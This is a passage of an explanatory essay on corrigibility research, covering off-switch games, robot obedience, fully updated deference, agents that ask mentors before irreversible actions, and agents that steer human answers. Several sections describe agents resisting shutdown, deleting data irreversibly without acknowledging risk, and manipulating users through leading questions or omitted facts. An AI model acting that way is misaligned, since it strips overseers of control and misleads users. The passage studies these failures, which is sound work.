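If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the better of acting and stopping is

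Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The σ² term grows with the agent's doubt and with how closely her permission follows the plan's true worth. The |μ| term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. The agent asks as long as the σ² term is larger.

In the researchers' calculations, the agent was most useful when its doubt about the goal matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing a plan to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

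### Learning reduces the agent's reasons to obey

An agent that works with someone for months learns from her orders, so its doubt about what she wants shrinks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who orders a robot to take one of ten actions at each step. The robot has to infer her preferences, which are weights on ten features of the actions. She sometimes orders an action that isn't the best for her, and the robot can obey or do what it thinks she would prefer.

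A robot with a correct model of the person giving it orders never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, and it does better unless that person is perfectly rational. It has to disobey sometimes to do better. In the simulations, it obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. This is sometimes what people want. For example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over in the snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident.

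The result depends on the robot's model being right. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

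Suppose the agent in the manager's shared folder has a model that covers the age and size of files, but not whether an auditor needs them. The manager tells it to keep a large report from five years ago. If nothing in the model can explain that order, the agent will treat it as a mistake and delete the file. In the off-switch example, an agent that thinks a plan is 98% likely to be good when the true probability is 70% will act without asking and average −2. It would have averaged 3.8 if it had asked the fallible judge.

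Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to catch such errors. For example, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not make the others perform worse in the long run.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a broken agent that would pass the trial. It confuses two actions and always performs the worse one. In the shared folder, it might record both archiving and deleting as "remove". It would correctly predict "remove" each time the manager archived a file, then start deleting files when the trial ended.

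Carey's main example is an agent with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The agent can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. With the sign error, it values the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says and however much it learns about her. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from all the other cases. Her average result is therefore negative whatever orders she gives.

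An off switch that the agent may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it. If the designers build the agent so that it must obey an order to stop, the average rises to 0.9, since a working agent earns 1 and the person stops a faulty one. But the faulty agent can still cause the loss if it finds a way to avoid receiving the order.

Carey considers rewarding the agent for stopping. If the reward is large, the agent always stops and does no work. If it equals the reward the agent expects from carrying on, the agent still avoids the switch whenever doing so brings even a tiny gain, such as reusing the switch's parts. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, that works even when the rest of the agent is wrong, and that the agent has no reason to remove.

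Carey chose the 10% error rate for illustration, so the example shows how doubt can fail to protect people but doesn't estimate how often it will. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether these agents' treating being switched off as evidence about their goal is an advantage or a flaw. It is an advantage only if the agent interprets the evidence correctly.

### Fully updated deference

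In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into an objection to the whole approach.

Suppose an agent has narrowed its user's goal to two possibilities, which it considers equally likely, when it sees her reach for the off switch. If it lets her switch it off, she will pursue the true goal herself and achieve a value of 60. If it stays on and compromises between the two goals, it will achieve 50. Of these two options, it should let her switch it off. But if it can stay on, study her until it knows which goal is right, and then use its greater abilities to achieve 100, it should resist.

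An agent may still have some doubt after it has gathered all the evidence it can. According to Arbital, this doubt doesn't restrain the agent, which averages over the remaining possible goals and pursues the average as if it were a fixed goal. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still unsure. If its method of learning leads to the wrong goal, it will stop deferring even though its goal is wrong.

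Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a dialogue. An AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Its makers try to shut it down, and argue that it needs them to get the colour right. It asks for their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI's question was sincere and the answer was true, but the answer made the AI more dangerous because its doubt about the colour was its only reason to defer.

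#### Russell's replies

Astral Codex Ten published several replies from Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, along with answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell's main reply was that an AI could become certain that the goal was paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. He argued that if they left out the true goal but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

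Russell also pointed out that staying on to gather evidence is itself a plan. Unless the agent is sure that staying on is harmless, it should ask about it as it would about any other plan. The agent might be using scarce resources, for example, or blocking a railway line.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects the search to be worthwhile, which can happen before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from what they value. Nobody would need to switch off an agent with a perfect rule, but if the programmers had left out one line of the rule, the agent wouldn't let them add it.

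Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9% figure measures the result people get, which designers can't determine from the program. Carey's sign error is a small coding mistake that makes the program rank the worst outcome as the best. The objection is weaker as a prediction about any particular agent, because it doesn't establish how soon the agent's doubt will run out. For example, an agent that tidies folders and hasn't heard about the audit still has plenty to ask.

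Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* says that to keep deferring, an agent would have to allow that its formula for learning from people might be wrong in a way it can't treat as one more uncertainty to average over. Nobody has a good formal account of this kind of doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) doesn't rely on doubt alone. It argues that, across a broad class of problems, an agent that maximizes a single reward can't meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction. The agent it proposes has separate goals in strict order of priority, and considers its task only after satisfying the safety goals.

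### When the agent and the user know different things

An agent can have a good reason not to ask even if its model of the user is correct. In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side know something that the other doesn't.

In their example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

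| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run this?", the user can base her answer only on which version her own system runs. She should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. When the agent asks, the user then knows the code is newer and can refuse if it would crash her computer, which raises the average to 1.75. This disobedience is mild because the agent skips the question only where a mistake would mean a loss of 1.

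If the agent can also tell her which code it has, she can approve exactly the right cases, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that any agent that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. A permission request that describes the plan properly can therefore remove a reason to act without asking.

Passing on a little more information may not be enough, and can even make the agent ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the agent always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the whole number, the agent's best strategy is to run one kind of code without asking. In other examples, adding one message to those the agent can send makes it go from always deferring to almost never deferring. In these cases, the average result for the user and agent together never falls, but the user makes fewer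 of the decisions.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes other assumptions. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two plans. When the user rejects the first plan and tells the agent to switch off, the agent does better by staying on and proposing the second plan in the next round. Letting the user answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "switch off" solves this problem, because "switch off" then means she wants neither plan. Deference also weakens when people misjudge long plans or when each answer takes up their time. The agents that failed to defer usually paused or became more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the user had rejected, so failing the strict test need not be disastrous.

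### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If an agent can predict what its user would say, it could save her time by acting on the prediction. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, argued about this with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's page about AI that carries out limited orders.

Christiano takes an agent that is safe when it consults people and modifies it. Whenever the original would consult someone, the modified agent does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the answer and acts as if it had received it. Christiano's weak claim is that the modified agent will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original would also have failed. The strong claim is that, if the user behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe that the original would have avoided.

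Christiano wants such an agent because consulting people about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if those people needed advice from other AI systems that also had to consult people. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the same idea and adds that a predicted person could be better than the real one because the predicted person can think for longer.

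Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", then listed possible problems. For example, when the agent finally asks a real question, the user hasn't seen the previous 99 that it answered for her, so she may respond differently from someone who had followed the work from the start. Yudkowsky also doubted that the kinds of agent people ought to build would predict well enough at the most critical moments.

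Yudkowsky's objection to the strong claim uses ten barrels that the user can look into but the agent can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the user says "red" for each. The tenth holds white balls, but the agent predicts "red". That is reasonable given the user's earlier answers, but anyone who can see the balls knows it is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks cases like this are the reason to keep people involved.

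Small errors can also add up. Suppose the user would give an important warning in about one round out of 100. Silence is the best prediction in each round, but an agent that predicts it 100 times never hears the warning. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would consider the warning more likely with each round that passed without it. Yudkowsky answered that a system with only partial knowledge of the user might miss this, and that there may be a gradual decline rather than a final round.

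They also disagreed about how bad a wrong prediction would be. Christiano expected such mistakes to look like ordinary errors, because an agent needs only a crude model of people to know that they wouldn't order something that kills them. Yudkowsky worried that even an agent that predicts correctly might search through many proposals and find one that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill her.

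In the off-switch example, an agent that is 70% sure its plan is good will also predict that a perfect judge would probably say yes. If it acts on that prediction, it averages −2, the same as if it had never thought of asking. Actually asking averages 7, because the judge knows something the agent doesn't. The agent's prediction is wrong in the 30% of cases where the plan is bad, so the example doesn't contradict Christiano's weak claim. But it does show that predicted answers can safely replace real ones only where the agent already knows enough to act.

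The occasional real questions let the agent discover its mistakes, but they may come too late. If it consults the manager on 1% of decisions, then for any given kind of decision it will predict her answer about 99 times for each time it asks. If it wrongly predicts that she would approve deleting old reports, it could delete dozens before she finds out.

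## Asking for help where a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that wrongly deletes old reports from a shared drive may learn from the mistake, but if the drive erases files immediately, the reports can't be recovered. Surgical robots and self-driving cars often risk permanent harm too. They need a way to learn what is dangerous without doing it, and asking someone who already knows is the obvious candidate.

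### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of behavior and keep what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of this approach with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. It cannot tell from what it has seen which is which, and once it picks one, it can never go back and try the other.

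Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, or that someone resets it to its starting point from time to time. Others define success in a way that hides the problem. Under one definition, an agent in Hell performs perfectly because no action there would do better. More thorough exploration doesn't help either. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in any environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

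Small risks also multiply. If each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Safety of each step | Chance of surviving 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Learning theorists usually measure success by the average loss per step, which can fall even as the agent's cumulative chance of catastrophe rises. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in its first million, and each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Its mistake rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but its chance of having avoided catastrophe also falls, from 37% to 0.004%.

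### A model of asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model in which the total chance of catastrophe is what counts. They use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, from a serious medical error to a crashed vehicle. Each of T steps goes as follows:

1. The agent receives an input x, which describes its situation.
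2. It chooses an action itself or queries a mentor.
3. If it queries, the mentor reveals what they would do in that situation, and the agent does it.
4. The step has a payoff μ(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet.

The agent never sees the payoff. This is realistic, since a driver, for example, finds out whether a turn ended in a crash but not how likely a crash was. The agent learns about danger only from the mentor.

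Multiplying the payoffs gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

R = μ₁(x₁, m₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, m_T) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Here mₜ is the mentor's action at step t and yₜ is the agent's. If each of the mentor's 1,000 actions is 99.99% safe and each of the agent's is 99.9% safe, the products are about 90% and 37%, and the regret is 0.54.

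Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries to fall to zero as T, the planned length of the job, grows. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the regret can't shrink during a single job, because the agent can't undo risks it has already taken. The guarantee instead applies across jobs of different planned lengths. An agent with a longer job ahead has to be more careful from the start.

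The agent can ask less over time only if advice about one situation is useful in another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is how much safety changes when the agent in situation x follows the advice it received in x′. This change can be at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would hold only if the description of the X-rays placed those two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far its current situation is from earlier ones.

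The model does not guarantee that the agent can wait safely. This fits a car in moving traffic better than an agent tidying a folder, which can leave the files alone. If waiting is safe, an agent that asks for help too rarely can leave work undone instead of causing a catastrophe.

### The worst case

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an agent's query rate falls to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

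In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the researchers divide this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, especially near the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. The researchers choose more sections than the agent has queries, but fewer than it has steps, so the agent never asks about most sections, although it visits them many times.

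Suppose a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections, the agent makes 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. On average, a wrong action has a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about one in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

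Adding more sections wouldn't necessarily make this worse. With a million sections, local generalization would keep each mistake so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The result assumes that the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. As the job gets longer, it has more sections, and no simple rule connects the right action in one section with the right action in another. So the proof doesn't show that every agent that asks less and less will cause a catastrophe.

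### How an agent can safely ask less

Plaut and colleagues' second result is an algorithm for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that a machine could learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm's regret and query rate both go to zero.

One measure of whether a class is learnable is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of policies that delete every file older than some cut-off date has a VC dimension of 1. For any one file, some cut-off deletes it and another keeps it, but no cut-off deletes the newer of two files and keeps the older one. In the worst-case proof, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

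If the VC dimension is finite, the algorithm also needs inputs that are spread out, meaning that an adversary may influence which inputs are likely but can't concentrate them on a few points. The algorithm can handle any inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing the inputs. This number is infinite for cut-off dates measured on a continuous scale, because the adversary can keep choosing dates between the latest known deletion and the earliest known file to keep.

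For a choice between two actions, the algorithm works like this:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, query the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. If there was no query, pick a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
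4. Find the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If it isn't similar enough, query the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, act.

Suppose the agent in the shared folder is about to delete a spreadsheet. It first looks for similar files that the manager told it to delete. If the only similar files are ones she told it to keep, it asks before deleting the spreadsheet.

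The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. An agent that used only the weights could make its few mistakes where they were most dangerous. When the agent uses both, the number of mistakes multiplied by the greatest risk from any one of them approaches zero as the job gets longer. The agent never has to try an action to find out whether it is safe.

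### When the agent's actions change what happens next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations. But an agent that makes a mistake will face situations that the mentor would never have met. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the theory to environments where the agent's actions affect its next state, the agent cannot return from some states, and nobody resets it. The agent must also earn rewards, not just avoid harm. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven falls further behind at every later step.

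They build their algorithm from an ordinary learner that sees the right answer after every step. They first let this learner see answers only at randomly chosen steps, then require it to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe as the 2024 model defines it.

The last part of the proof shows that the same algorithm also earns high reward. The agent never sees payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This lets the researchers choose payoffs that measure how far the agent drifts from the states that the mentor would reach. The agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor if it stays close to those states and nearly always takes the action that the mentor would take. Its total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on its safety shortfall. The safety bound goes to zero, so the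 average shortfall in reward per step does too.

This average is enough to rule out lasting disasters. If Heaven gave a reward of 1 per step and Hell gave 0, an agent with a 10% chance of entering Hell at the start would have an average shortfall of about 0.1 however long it ran.

The guarantee strengthens slowly as the job gets longer. If n numbers describe a state and T is the length of the job, the bounds on queries and regret both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one number, the bound on the query rate halves when the job becomes 16 times as long. With ten, halving it takes a job about four million times as long, because the agent has to collect advice from across a much larger space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could greatly improve this, but say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

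### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take an approach that doesn't measure similarity. Their agent has a belief about which of many world-models is true. Each world-model predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any sequence of actions.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the agent's pessimism. At each step, the agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward across these models and finds the plan with the highest score.

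Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that deleted files go to a recycle bin, a 27% chance that the IT department can restore them, and a 3% chance that they are permanently lost. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first two possibilities, which add up to 97%. If β is 0.98, it must also consider permanent loss, and it judges deletion by that outcome.

Such an agent avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it good strategies that it wouldn't risk trying. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if that estimate beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, since every plan might then lead to no further reward.

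Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the erasure of a firm's last backup. One of the agent's world-models matches the true world exactly until that event, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those that the agent considers, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers. The probability that it never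 causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world-model at the start, and c is the initial probability of the model with zero reward divided by w. If c · w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a 99% probability. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could in effect make w much larger.

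The main advantage is that the designers don't have to describe the bad event or even recognise it when it happens. It only has to be detectable by some program within the computing limits set for the world-models. However, the mentor can still cause the event, and the agent is just as reluctant to cause good events that have never happened before.

Nobody can run this agent in a realistic setting. To be confident that its models include the true world, the designers would need an enormous set, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. At every step, the agent would have to update the probabilities of all these models and search for the best plan across them. Cohen and Hutter say this is tractable only with very simple models. They also prove only what happens eventually, not how long it takes. Plaut and colleagues chose to measure distances partly to avoid this kind of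 updating and searching.

Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the design. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger the handover.

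The agent also hands over at random times so that it can learn from its mentors. In Ebtekar and Cohen's main analysis, the chance of starting a random handover is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. They prove how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. They also prove that the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does if L is large enough. The L needed doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event.

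Nobody can compute this agent exactly either. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An agent can't ask about a danger that it doesn't notice. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. Current agents often show no sign of noticing danger. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 65 unsafe actions by agents, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. Three quarters were irreversible, none was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Those agents gave nobody a chance to object, though some may have noticed the risk without mentioning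 it.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in a video game called CoinRun. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns the wrong goal because it coincided with the right one in training. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent tended to run to the right and ignore the coin. A second agent, trained on the new levels, acted as the mentor and took over for a step whenever the first agent asked.

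The researchers tested several rules for when the agent should ask for help, each on 1,000 levels. Five had the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, and all five did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unexpected place.

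Two other rules applied a standard detector of unusual inputs, one to the picture on the screen and the other to the agent's internal representation of it. They did better than the rules based on uncertainty about actions. But asking at random steps worked about as well as these two rules and significantly better than the other five. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because some came early, before the agent had missed the coin.

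To see what a good rule for asking would look like, the researchers trained two more rules on the test levels themselves, which wouldn't be possible in most real uses. One used the screen as input and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other used only the original agent's internal representation and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Both did far better than asking at random. The difference between them suggests that the agent didn't represent the coin internally, perhaps because it never needed to in order to earn its reward. If so, a similarity check based on the agent's internal representation would treat a level with a misplaced coin as familiar.

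*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a much broader comparison, called YRC-Bench, across 19 environments that include mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. An agent that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones, and an expert program can take over at any step. The agent has no access to the expert during training. Its score is its reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls, averaged over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, handing over the whole task scores about zero.

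The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 resulting policies. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was again surprisingly strong. Simple measures of the agent's confidence significantly outperformed the detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments, although the detector had done better in CoinRun. In 10 environments, a method trained on the test tasks with the expert present did substantially better than the best ordinary method, so there was much to gain from asking at better times than the ordinary methods did.

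These results are stronger evidence about performance than about safety, because the mentors were programs and failure only ended a game. If a mistake at one particular step would be fatal, an agent that asks at random on 20% of its steps would fail to ask at that step 80% of the time, however good its average score.

### Mentors who are mistaken or busy

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues measure regret by comparing the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a dangerous mentor can have no regret and still be dangerous. For any high-stakes use, the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor is available. An agent that can choose among several mentors might also pick a convenient one instead of a safe one.

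Asking a mentor what to do is easier for the mentor, in one way, than asking them to approve a plan. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. A person who approves or rejects an agent's plans has to spot the danger in a plan they might never have thought of.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take the quality of help into account. They used 134 simulated missions in tunnels, with simulated operators based on 27 real novices and experts. The robot learned to predict how much progress it would make with and without help, and to ask when help was likely to be worthwhile. They compared it with a robot that followed a fixed rule, such as asking after moving less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In simulations and in a study with a physical robot,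 the learned policy explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary requests. It also supported novices better without making experts less effective.

But if this robot expects poor help, it carries on alone. That is reasonable if carrying on is likely to waste only a few minutes in a tunnel, although an unreliable mentor is a reason to stop if the next step could be fatal.

A poor mentor can still be useful when mistakes do little harm. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program that never managed to cross a simulated frozen lake guided a learner that later crossed it in 98.5% of attempts. The learner kept the program's route but learned to avoid the holes, and falling into one only ended the attempt.

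Even a competent mentor may be unavailable when too many requests arrive at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. According to an account of a city hearing in SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, at least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

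Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure.

In the models of Plaut and colleagues, a single agent asks and the mentor answers before anything else happens. In San Francisco, one event made many cars unsure at once and made it harmful for them to stand still. Each car's request could have been sensible by itself. A company that relies on such requests needs enough people to answer them at the busiest hour, or cars that can get out of the way while they wait.

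## How an agent can steer the answers it gets

The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor assume that the mentor's advice depends only on the situation, not on how the agent asks. But an agent that writes its own questions to a person can influence the reply, and sometimes gains by doing so.

Suppose the agent in the manager's shared folder earns a reward for doing whatever she tells it to. Clearing out the six drafts is easy and worth 10. Clearing out the earlier years' reports is worth only 4 on average, because the agent has to check each one against the firm's record-keeping rules and often makes mistakes. The two readings of "old" are equally likely. If the agent asks neutrally and she answers truthfully, it earns 7 on average.

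The agent could instead ask, "Shall I go ahead and clear out those outdated drafts?" Suppose a manager who meant the earlier reports would say yes 60% of the time, because she is busy and the question sounds sensible. The agent then gets the easy job 80% of the time and earns 8.8 on average, but it also deletes the wrong files 30% of the time.

An agent whose reward depends on what she meant has the opposite incentive. Her answer is evidence about a goal she had before the agent asked, and a yes to the leading question is weak evidence because it leaves a 37.5% chance that she meant the earlier reports. If deleting the wrong files carries a penalty of 5, asking the leading question lowers this agent's average reward from 7 to 4.3. But the agent will avoid the question only if it knows how readily people say yes to it.

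An agent can steer an answer in several ways:

- It can choose whom to ask, such as a colleague who dislikes clutter instead of the one preparing for the audit.
- It can choose when to ask, such as late in the day, when the manager is likely to approve anything.
- It can word the question so that one answer sounds like the normal one.
- It can choose which options to list, for example by offering two kinds of deletion and not mentioning the archive.
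- It can leave out a fact that matters, such as that the drive erases files immediately.

Every statement in such a question can be true. The agent doesn't need to intend anything either. If training rewards finished jobs, questions that lead to easy jobs will earn more reward, and training will reinforce them. (Outsiders can also tamper with answers, but that is a security problem and doesn't depend on what the agent gains.)

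Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* argues that this incentive exists by default whenever an AI's goal involves its users. An agent that maximizes the probability of carrying out its user's instructions can raise that probability by getting the user to give easier ones, so it has a reason to do this unless its designers prevent it. If the designers fix the instruction first, for example as whatever the manager wrote at nine o'clock, the agent can only work on carrying it out, but it also has no reason to follow a correction she sends at ten.

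### A child asks a parent about a career

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can push its own goal towards something easier. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while already acting on it.

In one example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and asks one parent, whose answer decides which career becomes the child's goal. Success is easier in banking, so a child with the banker's reward function earns 10 and a child with the doctor's reward function earns 1. Whether the child can steer its own goal depends on what the parents would say.

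If the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because the right career is a fact about the family that the child can discover by asking either parent.

Now suppose each parent's answer is a separate coin toss. The process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks. But it is still influenceable, because in some families the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child's goal depends on which of them it asks.

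Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The process is riggable, and the child asks its mother because the 10 for banker is more than the 1 for doctor. Its mother answers honestly, but the child has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

The formal definitions use histories. A history h is everything the agent does and observes, and a learning process gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after each history. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value:

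V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

The policy affects this value in two ways. It affects how well the agent scores, and it affects which reward function does the scoring.

A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule that assigns reward functions to possible environments μ, whatever the agent does, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then change only what it knows about its environment. A process is unriggable if the agent's average final reward function, Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R, is the same for every policy.

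The family with the coin tosses shows why the two differ. In one possible case, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of banking without ruling out this case, so the rule would have to assign banking to it. A child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain of medicine, so the rule would also have to assign medicine to the same case, and no rule can assign both.

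Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process leads to the same best behavior as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments.

### How these agents misbehave

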